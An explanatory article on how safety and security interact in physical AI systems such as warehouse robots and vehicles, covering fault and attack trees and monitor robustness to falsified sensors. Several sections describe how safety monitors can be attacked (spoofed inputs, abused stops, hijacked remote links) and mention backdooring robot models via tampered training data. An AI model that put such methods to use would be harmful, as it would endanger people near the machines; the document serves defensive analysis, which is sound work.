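# Safety and security in physical AI systems: how they depend on each other, and how safety monitoring can be attacked

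## Safety, security and monitoring in machines controlled by AI

A physical AI system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides with learned software and acts on the physical world. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* uses the term for robots, robotic arms, drones and self-driving vehicles. The field is too new to have a standard name, and many researchers call largely the same machines "embodied AI". Around 5 million industrial robots are in use, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). Most repeat a single task, such as spray-painting cars, but more adaptable machines already sort goods in warehouses and drive taxis in large cities.

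Machines that move can hurt people, so manufacturers add safety monitors, which watch a machine and warn or intervene when harm is near. A monitor also adds sensors, software and connections, and often has the power to stop the machine. An attacker may be able to use any of these. Whether a monitor makes a machine safer overall therefore depends on both the accidents it prevents and the attacks it makes possible.

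### Faults and adversaries

Safety is freedom from unacceptable, unintended harm caused by faults, errors or unforeseen conditions. Security is protection against people who deliberately misuse, deceive or damage a system. However, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found that the meanings of both words vary considerably with context. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, point out that Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both.

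Engineers prepare differently for safety and security problems because the causes differ. For safety, they often specify a range of uncertainty that the machine must tolerate and design for the worst case within it. For security, according to the book *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021), they also need to understand an attacker's objectives, incentives and capabilities. Estimates of how often something goes wrong by chance are of little use against an attacker, who can choose when and where to act.

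The effects, however, can be identical. A lidar sensor measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to bounce off an object and return. Pulses that hit glass or another reflective surface may return by an indirect route, and the sensor then records points where nothing exists. In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) call these points ghosts, and they collected about 24,000 labelled frames across ten scenes, many with large glass walls, to train software that removes them. Better sensors have made the problem worse, because the higher sensitivity that extends a lidar's range also amplifies the weak indirect returns that create ghosts.

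Researchers at the University of Michigan produced the same kind of error on purpose. In *Autonomous vehicles can be fooled to see nonexistent obstacles* (The Conversation, 2020), they explained that false signals sent to a lidar can make a car's software register an obstacle that is not there, and the car may then brake abruptly or block traffic. Giving a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real is called spoofing. Whether the cause is a laser pulse or an unlucky reflection, the planning software receives a cluster of points in the road ahead and may brake. Feng and colleagues use these two cases to show how a security incident and a safety incident can converge.

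The cause of a problem also matters when someone has to fix it. Covering a pane of glass may stop a reflection, but it won't stop an attacker with a laser. Attackers can also make an attack look like a fault. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) warns that confusing the two may lead operators to the wrong remedy and eventually to severe disruption.

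### The layers of a physical AI system

Imagine a driverless cart that carries goods around a warehouse. It has a sensor for detecting people, an emergency stop, and a remote monitoring link through which technicians elsewhere can check on it. Feng and colleagues divide such systems into four layers, which look like this in the warehouse:

| Layer | What it contains | In the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
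| Sensors and motors | Sensors, actuators, power supply and basic wiring | The person-detecting sensor, wheels, brakes and battery |
| Operating software | Operating system, device drivers and the messaging between programs | The software that carries a stop command to the brakes |
| Learned decision-making | Perception, planning and control | The model that recognizes a person and the planner that picks a route |
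| Cloud services | Updates, training data, fleet records and remote diagnostics | The remote monitoring link and the server that sends new software |

Feng and colleagues present their division as a tool for analysis, and others are possible. It is mainly useful for tracing how attacks and faults spread through a system. A false light signal at the sensor can make the perception software detect an object that isn't there, which triggers emergency braking. An intruder on the internal messaging network can bypass the decision software and issue speed commands directly. Tampered training data can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, in a model that a robot will run much later and somewhere else. Feng and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't claim the list is complete. Ordinary faults spread along the same routes, so a sensor that has drifted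 out of calibration can corrupt planning just as a spoofed one can.

### What a safety monitor consists of

A safety monitor has three parts: inputs, a decision rule, and authority to act on the result. Machine-safety engineers use a similar division. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Siemens describe a safety function as detection, evaluation and reaction. They built one around a two-legged robot that moves small cubes between workstations. Detection uses an emergency-stop button and a light curtain (light beams across the open side of the work area). A fail-safe industrial controller evaluates their signals and sends a wireless stop command, and the robot stops while remaining upright. It cannot move again until someone clears the cause and acknowledges the stop.

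A decision rule can be simple even when learned software prepares its inputs. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a neural network used depth data to estimate how much of the space around a factory robot was occupied. The robot stopped if the occupied share of the inner zone exceeded 0.1 percent, and slowed to 70 percent of its normal speed if only the outer zone exceeded that threshold. The monitor intervened repeatedly during the factory trial as workers came to load and unload materials. It was a research prototype without safety certification.

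Safety monitors differ in how much authority they have over a machine's actions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the term "intervention authority" for who or what can modify, reject or replace an action. Some monitors only warn. The monitor in *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), for people and robots working side by side, has graded responses: reduced speed, a protective stop and an emergency stop. The paper gives machine-checked proofs that each is the least restrictive permissible response in a representative warning, danger or emergency state. Other monitors hand control to a person or, in a design called runtime assurance, to a simpler, verified controller.

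Giving a safety monitor more authority lets it prevent more harm, but also lets an attacker do more harm through it. An alarm alone cannot stop a cart, and it may reach a human operator too late to help. A monitor that can apply the brakes solves that problem, but anyone who can influence the monitor then has some influence over the brakes.

Monitors make two kinds of error. A false trip is an intervention when there is no hazard, and a missed trip is a failure to intervene when there is one. If a monitor intervenes when a risk score passes a threshold, moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. Reducing one without increasing the other requires better inputs or a better score. These errors are also hard to count, because when a cart stops and nobody gets hurt, the stop may have been needless or may have prevented an injury. Gao and colleagues note that calling an alarm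 false requires independent evidence about the hazard.

False trips can injure people even without an attacker. In May 2026, Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 vehicles in the United States because their collision-avoidance systems could brake earlier than drivers expected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the company had received 376 reports related to the system. Four described crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. Hyundai traced the problem to conservatively tuned camera software and estimated that 1 percent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Not all of these events clearly count as false trips, because the system may sometimes have braked early for a real vehicle ahead.

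### Where stopping is safe

A monitor also needs a safe state, the condition it puts a machine in when something is wrong. For the warehouse cart, this is usually a stop, with drive power cut and the brakes holding. Ding and colleagues explain that established machine-safety methods rely on the fact that industrial arms and driverless carts come to a harmless standstill when the power is off.

An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by stopping or shutting down. An airplane needs forward speed to stay up, and a small drone that cuts its motors falls on whatever is below. The safe state has to be some form of controlled flight followed by a landing, so sensing, control and power must all keep working until the aircraft is on the ground.

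Like an aircraft, a walking robot cannot be made safe just by cutting its power. A humanoid that loses power in mid-step falls over. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which depends on its balancing software. In the Siemens test cell, that software ran on the same onboard computer as the program that received the stop command, and the computer had no safety rating. The external equipment could therefore send a stop command by established methods, but could not guarantee that the robot would stop safely.

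The timing of a stop also matters, because a humanoid robot may lose its balance if it is stopped at the wrong moment. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a monitor to estimate continuously whether the robot would survive a stop in its current state, and to trigger the stop before a safe one becomes impossible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that when a robot is carrying a person or holding something hot or fragile, a controlled retreat or a safe unloading may be better than an immediate halt. Gill-Lakhowal's *Physical AI Safety* (2026) observes that stopping a physical action midway can create risks of its own, and this can apply even to ordinary industrial tasks.

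These differences determine what an attacker gains by causing a stop. For the cart, the main loss is availability, the share of time a system can do its job. For a drone or a walking robot, an unsuitable stop can itself cause injury. A stopped cart can also be dangerous if it blocks a fire exit.

### Four ways a monitor can add an attack path

An attack path is a sequence of steps an attacker can take to cause harm. A monitor can create a new attack path through its inputs, its interventions, its access to the rest of the system, or people's dependence on it. The warehouse robot is exposed in all four ways.

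An attacker can falsify the monitor's inputs, causing a false trip if the person-detecting sensor registers someone who is not there, or a missed trip if it fails to register someone who is. A false trip is a new harm, since a cart without the monitor would have kept going. A missed trip may only cancel the monitor's benefit, since a cart with no sensor might have hit the person anyway. However, it leaves people worse off than having no sensor if the warehouse has come to rely on the sensor, for instance by letting carts drive faster or letting staff walk among them.

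More elaborate checks also depend on trustworthy inputs. Gao and colleagues discuss RoboGuard, a program that compares a robot's plans with safety rules before the robot acts. An attacker who corrupts the description of the scene can invalidate the constraints that RoboGuard derives from it. Replaying old sensor data can cause similar trouble, because the data may look valid unless the system can verify when and where it originated.

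An attacker can also trigger the intervention without falsifying anything. Someone who steps in front of the cart, or presses its emergency stop without good reason, gives the monitor a true input and gets the designed response. Spoofing can produce the same response, but better sensors would help only against spoofing. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) reports that short false safety alerts can also have this effect on robots that take spoken commands through a language model. A filter that removed all such alerts would stop the attack, but the robot would also miss real warnings. The warehouse faces a similar tradeoff with its stop button, which would be harder to abuse if only authorized staff could press it, but slower to use in an emergency.

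The monitor's connections and privileges give attackers a third way in. Technicians use the remote monitoring link to examine the cart from a distance, and an intruder who takes over a technician's account may be able to do the same. A link that only sends status reports exposes information, but one that also accepts restart commands or new software could let the intruder control the cart, including where it delivers its load. The person-detecting sensor would offer little protection against a wrong delivery, because the cart could make one without coming near anybody.

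Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Graph* that alarms and faults lead operators to start diagnostic connections and maintenance modes, and that these temporary changes can expose a system to attacks that were impossible in normal operation. Their demonstration used a simulated chemical plant, so it does not measure how often this happens with robots. The same mechanism would apply in any warehouse where an unexplained stop prompts a technician to open a remote session with wider permissions than usual.

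Finally, an attacker can disable the monitor or, more slowly, wear down people's trust in it. Gao and colleagues warn that a failure in shared memory, power, scheduling or state estimation can take out a robot's main controller and its safeguards together, so an attacker could disable the monitor by targeting those shared parts instead of the monitor itself. Trust can wear down through false trips. If the cart stops ten times a shift when nobody is there, staff may start to ignore its alarms or ask for the sensor to be switched off. Repeated false trips, whether accidental or deliberate, could therefore lead to a missed trip that injures someone.

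Designers also have to decide what a machine should do when it loses the signal from its monitor. The Siemens robot stands still if it loses contact with the external controller. If the warehouse cart did the same, a broken or blocked sensor would not leave people unprotected, but anyone who could interrupt the signal could stop the cart. A cart that kept driving would avoid this disruption, but the people in the aisles would be unprotected, possibly without knowing it.

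## Theory: how safety and security requirements support or oppose each other

Safety and security requirements can support each other, conflict, or have nothing to do with each other. They conflict, for example, when a designer has to decide whether a cart should stop or keep driving after losing its monitor's signal. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes et al., 2015) compares methods for assessing plants against both accidents and attacks. It identifies four relations between safety and security that later researchers have kept: conditional dependency, mutual reinforcement, antagonism and independence.

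### The four relations

Conditional dependency means that one property cannot hold without the other. For example, a car that downloads its braking software is safe only if nobody can replace that software with their own. Security can also depend on safety. A robot that patrols a site at night cannot protect it after a fault makes the robot fall over.

Mutual reinforcement means that a measure for one property also helps the other. If a robot's brakes accept only messages with a valid cryptographic code, they ignore both messages that an intruder has forged and messages that electrical noise has corrupted. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that the benefit does not always go in both directions. A simple checksum, for instance, can detect messages corrupted by noise but not those forged by a competent attacker.

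Antagonism means that safety and security requirements or measures conflict. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to keep hijackers out. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out. French investigators concluded that he did so to destroy the aircraft, according to The Conversation's *Germanwings flight 4U9525*. The reinforced door also kept out anyone who might have stopped him.

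Safety and security requirements are independent when neither affects the other. For example, padding on a robot arm softens a collision but does not affect whether an outsider can read the robot's logs.

The same measure can fall under different relations depending on how engineers build it. A cryptographic check that takes too long will delay a stop command, and a robot with an expired key may ignore a genuine stop command. Engineers therefore need a way to trace what a measure does in a particular design, and most use trees.

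### Fault trees and attack trees

*A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) traces fault trees to Bell Labs in the 1960s. To draw one for the warehouse cart, an engineer starts at the top with the event to prevent, the cart hitting a person. This happens if a person is in the cart's path and the cart fails to stop. Both conditions are necessary, so an AND gate joins them. The cart fails to stop if its sensor misses the person or its brakes fail. Either is enough, so an OR gate joins them. The engineer keeps breaking events into their causes until more detail would not be useful. The events at the bottom of the tree are called leaves.

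A cut set is any group of leaves that together cause the top event. It is minimal if taking away any one leaf would prevent the event. The cart's tree has two minimal cut sets:

- A person is in the path, and the sensor misses them.
- A person is in the path, and the brakes fail.

All three leaves together would also cause a collision, but that set is not minimal, because one of the two failures is enough. Minimal cut sets show how few things have to go wrong to cause an accident. If a set has a single leaf, that one failure can cause the accident by itself.

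Attack trees, which followed in the 1990s, have the same structure as fault trees, but the top event is an attacker's goal and the leaves are steps the attacker can take. Each minimal cut set is therefore a complete plan of attack. In an example from *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), a thief who wants someone's PIN can either steal the notebook it is written in or break the encryption that protects it, which takes two steps that must both succeed.

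Fault trees and attack trees calculate probabilities differently at an OR gate. Suppose the two events under the gate have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. In a fault tree, the events happen by chance and occasionally both occur, so the probability of at least one is their sum minus the overlap, or 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. In an attack tree, as Kolb and colleagues explain, the gate takes the higher value, 0.2, because the attacker picks the route most likely to work.

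This changes which repairs are worth making. Cutting the less likely event's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the fault tree's result from 0.28 to about 0.21, but leaves the attack tree's result at 0.2 because the attacker would choose the other route anyway. Taking the higher value assumes that the attacker makes only one attempt. An attacker who can try both routes, without the first attempt affecting the second, has a 0.28 chance of success before the repair. Attack trees also often measure cost, time or skill instead of probability, because nobody has good statistics on how often a particular attack succeeds.

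### The locked door

A standard example in this literature of safety and security requirements conflicting is a door that is dangerous if locked during a fire but does not keep burglars out if unlocked.

Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a serious fire and a 10 percent chance that a burglar tries the door. The lock is electric, and people inside open it with a button that needs power. Half of all fires cut the power, and in 20 percent of the rest, someone cannot find the button in the smoke. When there is no fire, the power is out 2 percent of the time. A burglar can force the locked door in 20 percent of attempts, always gets through an unlocked one, and cannot reach the power supply.

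If the lock stays shut when the power fails, someone is trapped in 60 percent of fires, made up of the half in which the power is out and a fifth of the rest. If the lock opens when the power fails, someone is trapped in 10 percent of fires. This helps the burglar a little, because the door is open during the occasional power cut. Axis Communications' *fail safe vs fail secure* explains that most countries require locks that open on failure for any door on an escape route.

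Now the owner connects a fire alarm that releases the lock, and it works in 95 percent of fires. The alarm also goes off by mistake, which leaves the door unlocked for one hour a year in total. A burglar who turns up at random has a 1 in 8,760 chance of arriving during that hour, so these mistakes barely change the risk of burglary. But a burglar can also try to set off the alarm on purpose, and if that works 70 percent of the time, it is a much better way in than forcing the door.

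| Design | Someone trapped by fire, per year | Burglar gets in, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lock stays shut when power fails | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Lock opens when power fails | 0.1% | 2.16% |
| Alarm also releases the lock; false alarms happen only by chance | 0.005% | 2.16% |
| Alarm also releases the lock; the burglar can set it off | 0.005% | 7.06% |

If a fire alarm releases a lock, a burglar can get in by setting off the alarm. This adds a minimal cut set to the attack tree, consisting of the burglar arriving and setting off the alarm. No component has to fail, because the alarm and the lock both work as designed. Kolb and colleagues use the same case to illustrate how attackers exploit safety measures.

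The owner may well want to keep the alarm, because a trapped person could die, and in this example the alarm prevents one trapping for about every 52 extra burglaries. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to fix. A stronger lock would not help, because the burglar no longer forces the lock. Making the alarm harder to set off falsely would help, and so would a second locked door further inside, away from the escape route.

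### Redundancy against chance and against intent

Engineers often protect against a failing sensor by adding another. Suppose a cart has two sensors, each of which fails to detect people in one hour out of every 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. At that rate, both would fail together about once in 114 years of continuous operation.

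The multiplication is valid only if one sensor's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Fault tree and attack tree calculations both rely on this independence between leaves. The assumption can be wrong even without an attacker. Fog, for example, may blind both sensors at once, and safety engineers allow for such shared causes. An attacker who deceives both sensors is also a shared cause, and actively looks for weaknesses the sensors have in common.

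Suppose someone tries to deceive the cart's sensors once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of fooling one sensor, and because the sensors are the same model, whatever fools one has a 90 percent chance of fooling the other. An attempt therefore has a 45 percent chance of defeating both, which gives one double failure in about 222,000 hours. That is more than four times as often as by accident, even though attacks are very rare.

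With a third identical sensor, all three would fail by accident once in a billion hours. But if the attacker also fools the third sensor 90 percent of the time, the probability of a successful attack falls only from 0.45 to about 0.41. Replacing one of the original pair with a different kind of sensor would lower it further, to 0.25, if the attacker then needed a separate method with its own 50 percent chance of success.

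These figures are also illustrative, but the error they show is common. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) observe in *Cyber LOPA* that traditional risk assessment considers only physical failures. If anyone has a reason to attack a plant or robot, such an assessment will overstate its reliability.

Redundancy also requires choosing which error to guard against. If the cart stops whenever either sensor reports a person, an attacker has to deceive both sensors to cause a missed trip, but only the easier one to cause a false trip. If the cart stops only when both sensors report a person, false trips are harder to cause, but an attacker can make the cart hit someone by blinding one sensor. More elaborate voting rules can improve on both rules, but only while the attacker controls few enough of the inputs.

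### What existing notations can express

An engineer who wants to analyze accidents and attacks together needs a notation that can represent all four relations. Kolb and colleagues looked for every such notation in peer-reviewed work up to 2020. They searched three publication databases for "safety" and "security" and got 4,997 results, which they reduced to 2,714 by focusing on methods that use a formal model. Each selected paper then needed approval from at least two of three independent reviewers. They found 14 notations, or formalisms, and modelled the locked door in each where possible.

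| Formalism | How it works | Relations it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-fault trees | Merge both kinds of tree and add the order of events | All four |
| Boolean-driven Markov processes | Give each leaf a small model of its changing state | All four |
| Bayesian networks | Link events through tables of conditional probabilities | All four |
| Alloy, Event-B | Describe the system in logic and check its properties | All four |
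| Component fault trees | Build a large tree from modules, with attacks among the leaves | All four, if they include a NOT gate |
| State/event fault trees | Allow some failures only in certain states | All four, but safety can depend on security and not the reverse |
| Fault tree/attack trees, FACT graphs, attack tree bow-ties, threats-hazards-opportunities framework | Mostly attach attacks to the causes of a fault | Independence, and safety's dependence on security; antagonism generally needs an added NOT gate |
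| STAMP, SysML, AADL | Describe control or system architecture | None directly, though analysis may uncover conflicts |

AND and OR gates alone cannot express antagonism between safety and security requirements. This takes a NOT gate, or something equivalent, because a single condition causes harm both when it is true and when it is false. For example, a door lets in a burglar if it is unlocked and traps people in a fire if it is not.

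The conflict between safety and security was particularly clear when the team wrote the door's requirements in Event-B. One rule required the door to open in a fire, and another required it to stay shut during a burglary. The two rules are consistent only if a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time. The team considered that assumption unrealistic, and it is even less realistic when the burglar can start the fire.

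A survey of 14 formalisms for analyzing safety and security together found that none had a construct made for the interaction between the two, or a measure designed to quantify it. Seven simply combined fault trees with attack trees. *Model-Based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues, 2023), the final version of the survey, reached the same conclusion.

A special construct may not be necessary, since five of the formalisms can already express all four relations, though sometimes awkwardly. For example, an attack-fault tree represents antagonism by setting an event's probability to zero when its opposite occurs. Kolb and colleagues call this "somewhat artificial", and an engineer reading the diagram could easily overlook the conflict. Larger examples would help settle the question, but the survey found none. The biggest attack-fault tree had 24 gates,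 and a real robot would need far more.

### Starting from control instead of failure

STAMP, in the last row of the table, is a theory of accidents. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson based a method on it, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson argues that many accidents in complex systems happen because the system as a whole does not keep its behaviour within safe limits, even though no component has failed. *UniSTPA* (2025) credits William Young and Leveson with extending STPA to security, as STPA-Sec.

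An analyst using STPA-Sec first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The next step is to draw who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands that go down and the information that comes back. The analyst then asks how each command could cause harm. For the cart's stop command, there are four possibilities:

- The command does not come when a person is in the way.
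- It comes when stopping is itself dangerous, for instance in front of a fire exit.
- It comes too late.
- It ends too soon, and the cart moves off while the person is still there.

Finally, the analyst looks for ways each of these could happen. STPA-Sec differs from the original method only in this step, where the analyst considers deliberate causes as well as accidental ones.

Young and Leveson argue that security analysts ask too early who might attack and how. In their view, whether a disruption is deliberate matters less than whether the system can withstand it. Their method, STPA-Sec, works well for finding problems. It would list the false fire alarm as an unlock command given at the wrong time, even if nobody had thought of burglars. However, intent matters a great deal for judging how likely a problem is, as the example of the two sensors shows, and STPA-Sec does not itself assign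 probabilities. Kolb and colleagues also describe it as a manual process that needs expert knowledge and is better suited to discovering conflicts than to recording them in a model.

Trees and STPA-Sec are therefore more useful together than as alternatives, and some researchers have started to combine such methods. *UniSTPA* reports that one team combined a related method, STPA-SafeSec, with a Bayesian network to quantify the risks of connected automated vehicles. It also notes that most such studies cover individual modules of conventional self-driving systems. Far fewer studies cover systems in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving commands. These systems have fewer separate controllers to diagram.

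### Attempts to fill the gap since 2023

Some newer work improves the measurements. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) distinguishes attacks from faults within one tree, because assigning a cost makes sense for an attack but not for a random failure. Its algorithm finds every attack for which no alternative is both cheaper and more likely to succeed, rather than a single best attack. This gives defenders a better picture of the attacker's options, but it doesn't measure the tradeoff between safety and security.

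Other researchers have added defences to the trees. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) cites the Twente survey's finding and combines attacks, faults and countermeasures in one model. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) applies the same kind of tree to electricity grids and aerospace. A countermeasure in such a tree blocks harm, so the fire alarm is harder to represent because it blocks one harm and enables another.

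Safety and security requirements often conflict in the response to a problem, after the point where a fault tree or attack tree ends. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (Arnaboldi and Aspinall, 2022) models the six-hour outage of Facebook's services in October 2021. A faulty update had taken servers offline, and engineers could have repaired them remotely if a security response had not cut off their access. The paper uses a bow-tie diagram, which has causes on the left, the central event in the middle, and responses and consequences on the right. Arnaboldi and Aspinall found that they needed the right-hand side to represent antagonism between safety and security.

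*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found many more studies of how security affects safety than of how safety affects security. It also found that researchers concentrate on harmful interactions and rarely analyze how one property could help the other.

The Safety Graph of Podder and colleagues comes closest to filling the gap because it treats a safety response as a step that can make further attacks possible. They modelled 32 faults in their simulated chemical plant, with five or six prescribed responses to each, and used planning software to search for any sequence of events that ended in a ruptured reactor. No such sequence existed when the model included only attacks and faults, but the software found one once they added the safety responses. It depended on a routine check during which operators connected a computer that was normally offline.

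The method shows whether a dangerous sequence exists but doesn't estimate its likelihood, and it assumes that the outcome of every safety response is fixed in advance. This assumption is reasonable for a plant with written procedures, but less so for a robot whose responses depend on a learned model. Within these limits, the method can also test remedies. When Podder and colleagues had the operators skip the check, the sequence disappeared, but the check's protection against faults was lost too. Isolating the computer from the rest of the network also blocked the sequence, and the operators could still carry out the check.

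## Theory: what a monitor can guarantee when its inputs are attacked

An attack tree can show that deceiving a safety monitor leads to harm, but not how much deception the monitor can withstand. Control theorists have studied this limit for runtime assurance, a design in which a monitor switches control from an unverified controller to a simpler, verified fallback. They can calculate how many of the monitor's inputs an attacker can falsify before safety is no longer guaranteed.

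### Runtime assurance and Simplex

Runtime assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented Simplex as a way to change a control system's software safely while the system is running. Crenshaw's (2008) dissertation on the design describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

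In the warehouse cart, a learned planner could choose the route and speed while a monitor watches the distance to the nearest person. If the distance gets too short, the monitor hands control to a fallback, a small program that only brakes. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the fallback, but they can replace the planner without verifying either again. The fallback has to keep the cart safe, but as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't have to match the planner's abilities.

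The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

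The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose the cart travels at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 2 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the cart covers another metre, so the monitor has to act when a stationary person is still 3 metres away. The distance would be longer if the planner could speed the cart up during the delay. A fallback that can recover from more situations leaves the planner more freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses several fallbacks on a mobile robot for this reason.

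This calculation protects the person only if the distance reading is right. The usual guarantee assumes that the monitor receives the machine's true state: the positions, speeds and other quantities that determine how it will move next. Some versions allow for errors, but only random ones that occur at a known rate. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks that data keep arriving and that values are within a reasonable range. These checks can catch a dead sensor or an out-of-range reading, but an attacker can supply false readings that arrive on time and stay within the range.

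### Outvoting a false sensor

Suppose the cart has two distance sensors, and one reads 2 metres while the other reads 6. At least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third sensor also reads 6, the monitor can reject the reading of 2 by majority vote, provided that at most one sensor is wrong. If two could be wrong, they might be the two that agree, and the cart would need five sensors to guarantee that most are correct. In this simple case, the cart needs at least 2q + 1 sensors to tolerate q wrong ones.

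Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If an attacker can falsify at most q of q + 1 sensors, at least one reading is true, and any false reading will disagree with it. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) shows that recovering the true values when some readings are false is equivalent to a problem in error-correcting codes, which restore a message after some of its symbols have changed.

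Most machines combine sensors that measure different things, so the number of sensors alone does not determine how many false ones a monitor can tolerate. Suppose the cart moves along a straight aisle, with two sensors for its distance from the end wall and three for its speed. If all five measured the same thing, three correct sensors could outvote two false ones. But if one of the distance sensors reads a metre too long, the monitor cannot determine which distance is right. The speed sensors don't help, because their readings would be the same wherever in the aisle the cart had started. The monitor therefore cannot tolerate even one false sensor on this cart.

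Control theorists call a system observable if its sensor readings over time, together with a model of how it moves, determine its state. One distance sensor makes the cart observable, since the change in distance gives the speed, but speed sensors alone do not. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) defines a system as k-sparse observable if it remains observable after the removal of any k sensors. The cart is 1-sparse observable because removing any one sensor leaves at least one distance sensor. It is not 2-sparse observable because removing two can leave none.

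Secure state estimation means recovering a system's true state from partly false readings. Without measurement noise, this is always possible with q false sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable, meaning that the state can still be determined after any 2q sensors are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) explains that this condition cannot hold if half or more of the sensors are false.

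### When the guarantee survives an attack

A monitor may not need the full state. The cart's monitor needs the distance to the nearest person but not the cart's position in the building. In October 2026, Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, used this difference to work out when runtime assurance can withstand false inputs. The result depends on three terms:

- A channel is one stream of measurements that reaches the monitor.
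- The safety-relevant output is the quantity, or set of quantities, to which the safety limit applies.
- The trigger set is the range of conditions in which the monitor should leave the unverified controller in charge.

Al-Eryani considered a monitor that intervenes only once the safety-relevant output has left the trigger set. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against an attacker who controls any q channels if and only if the safety-relevant output can still be recovered after any 2q channels are removed. If x is the state and Hx is the safety-relevant output, this means that any change in x that cannot be detected from the remaining channels must leave Hx unchanged.

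The condition is sufficient because any two states that could explain the readings must give the same safety-relevant output. Each state explains the readings if at most q channels are false, so all but at most 2q channels are consistent with both states. Under the condition, those remaining channels determine the safety-relevant output. The monitor can therefore determine whether the system is near danger, even if it cannot determine the rest of the state. It can then switch at the right time to the fallback, which keeps the system safe.

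The condition is necessary because, without it, a safe situation and an unsafe one can produce identical readings, as with four distance sensors split two against two. A monitor that must not interrupt the safe situation will then not interrupt the unsafe one either. More computing power or a better detection algorithm would not help, because the readings do not differ.

The proof assumes a linear model of the system, noiseless measurements and an immediate response. The attacker can send any values through the corrupted channels and can influence the unverified controller, but cannot switch to different channels during the attack. The proof that the condition is necessary also assumes that the unverified controller can push the system into the hidden unsafe state. If the actuators are too limited for that, the system may be safe even though it fails the condition.

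Part of this result has a precedent in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024), which showed that safe control can be possible when the full state is uncertain, as long as the uncertainty does not affect the safety limit. Al-Eryani applied this idea to a monitor that switches controllers and proved that the condition is necessary for that monitor.

### How many false channels one network tolerates

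Al-Eryani's example is a mobile phone network, in which a learned controller balances traffic among six cells arranged in a ring. The monitor has to prevent overload. It has six channels based on measurements from phones, which an attacker could own, and two based on counters inside the base stations. The number of corrupted channels it can tolerate depends on what the safety limit covers:

| Safety limit applies to | Corrupted channels tolerated |
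|---|---|
| The load of each of the six cells | 1 |
| The load of one cell, or of two on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| The load of each of three cells | 1 |
| The total load | 3 |

A limit on the total is easier to check because it doesn't depend on how the load is divided. If the readings do not determine whether some traffic is in one cell or its neighbour, the monitor can check a limit on the sum of the two cells but not on either cell alone. The row for three cells shows that narrowing the limit does not always help.

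Trusted channels made a larger difference. With three base-station counters instead of two, and a limit on every cell, the network could tolerate two corrupted channels if the attacker could choose any of them, and all six phone-based channels if the attacker could corrupt only those. The three counters were enough to determine the load in every cell, so the monitor no longer needed the phones. Two counters were not enough to do this, so the network tolerated only one corrupted channel even if the attacker could not corrupt the counters.

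These numbers come from one model of one small network. Al-Eryani also tested 32 networks of various shapes and found that a limit on total load raised the tolerable number in 78 percent of them, but in none of those arranged as a chain. The theorem itself covers any system that meets its assumptions. An engineer could apply it to a suitable model of a robot, but would have to calculate the robot's own numbers.

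A trusted channel may also be harder to find on a robot. A counter inside a base station is difficult to reach from a phone, but a robot's sensors are exposed to outside light, sound and magnetic fields, and experimenters have spoofed many kinds of sensor. Tan and colleagues cite an attack on the wheel-speed measurements used by a vehicle's anti-lock brakes. Any guarantee that depends on trusting a channel is lost if an attacker can influence that channel.

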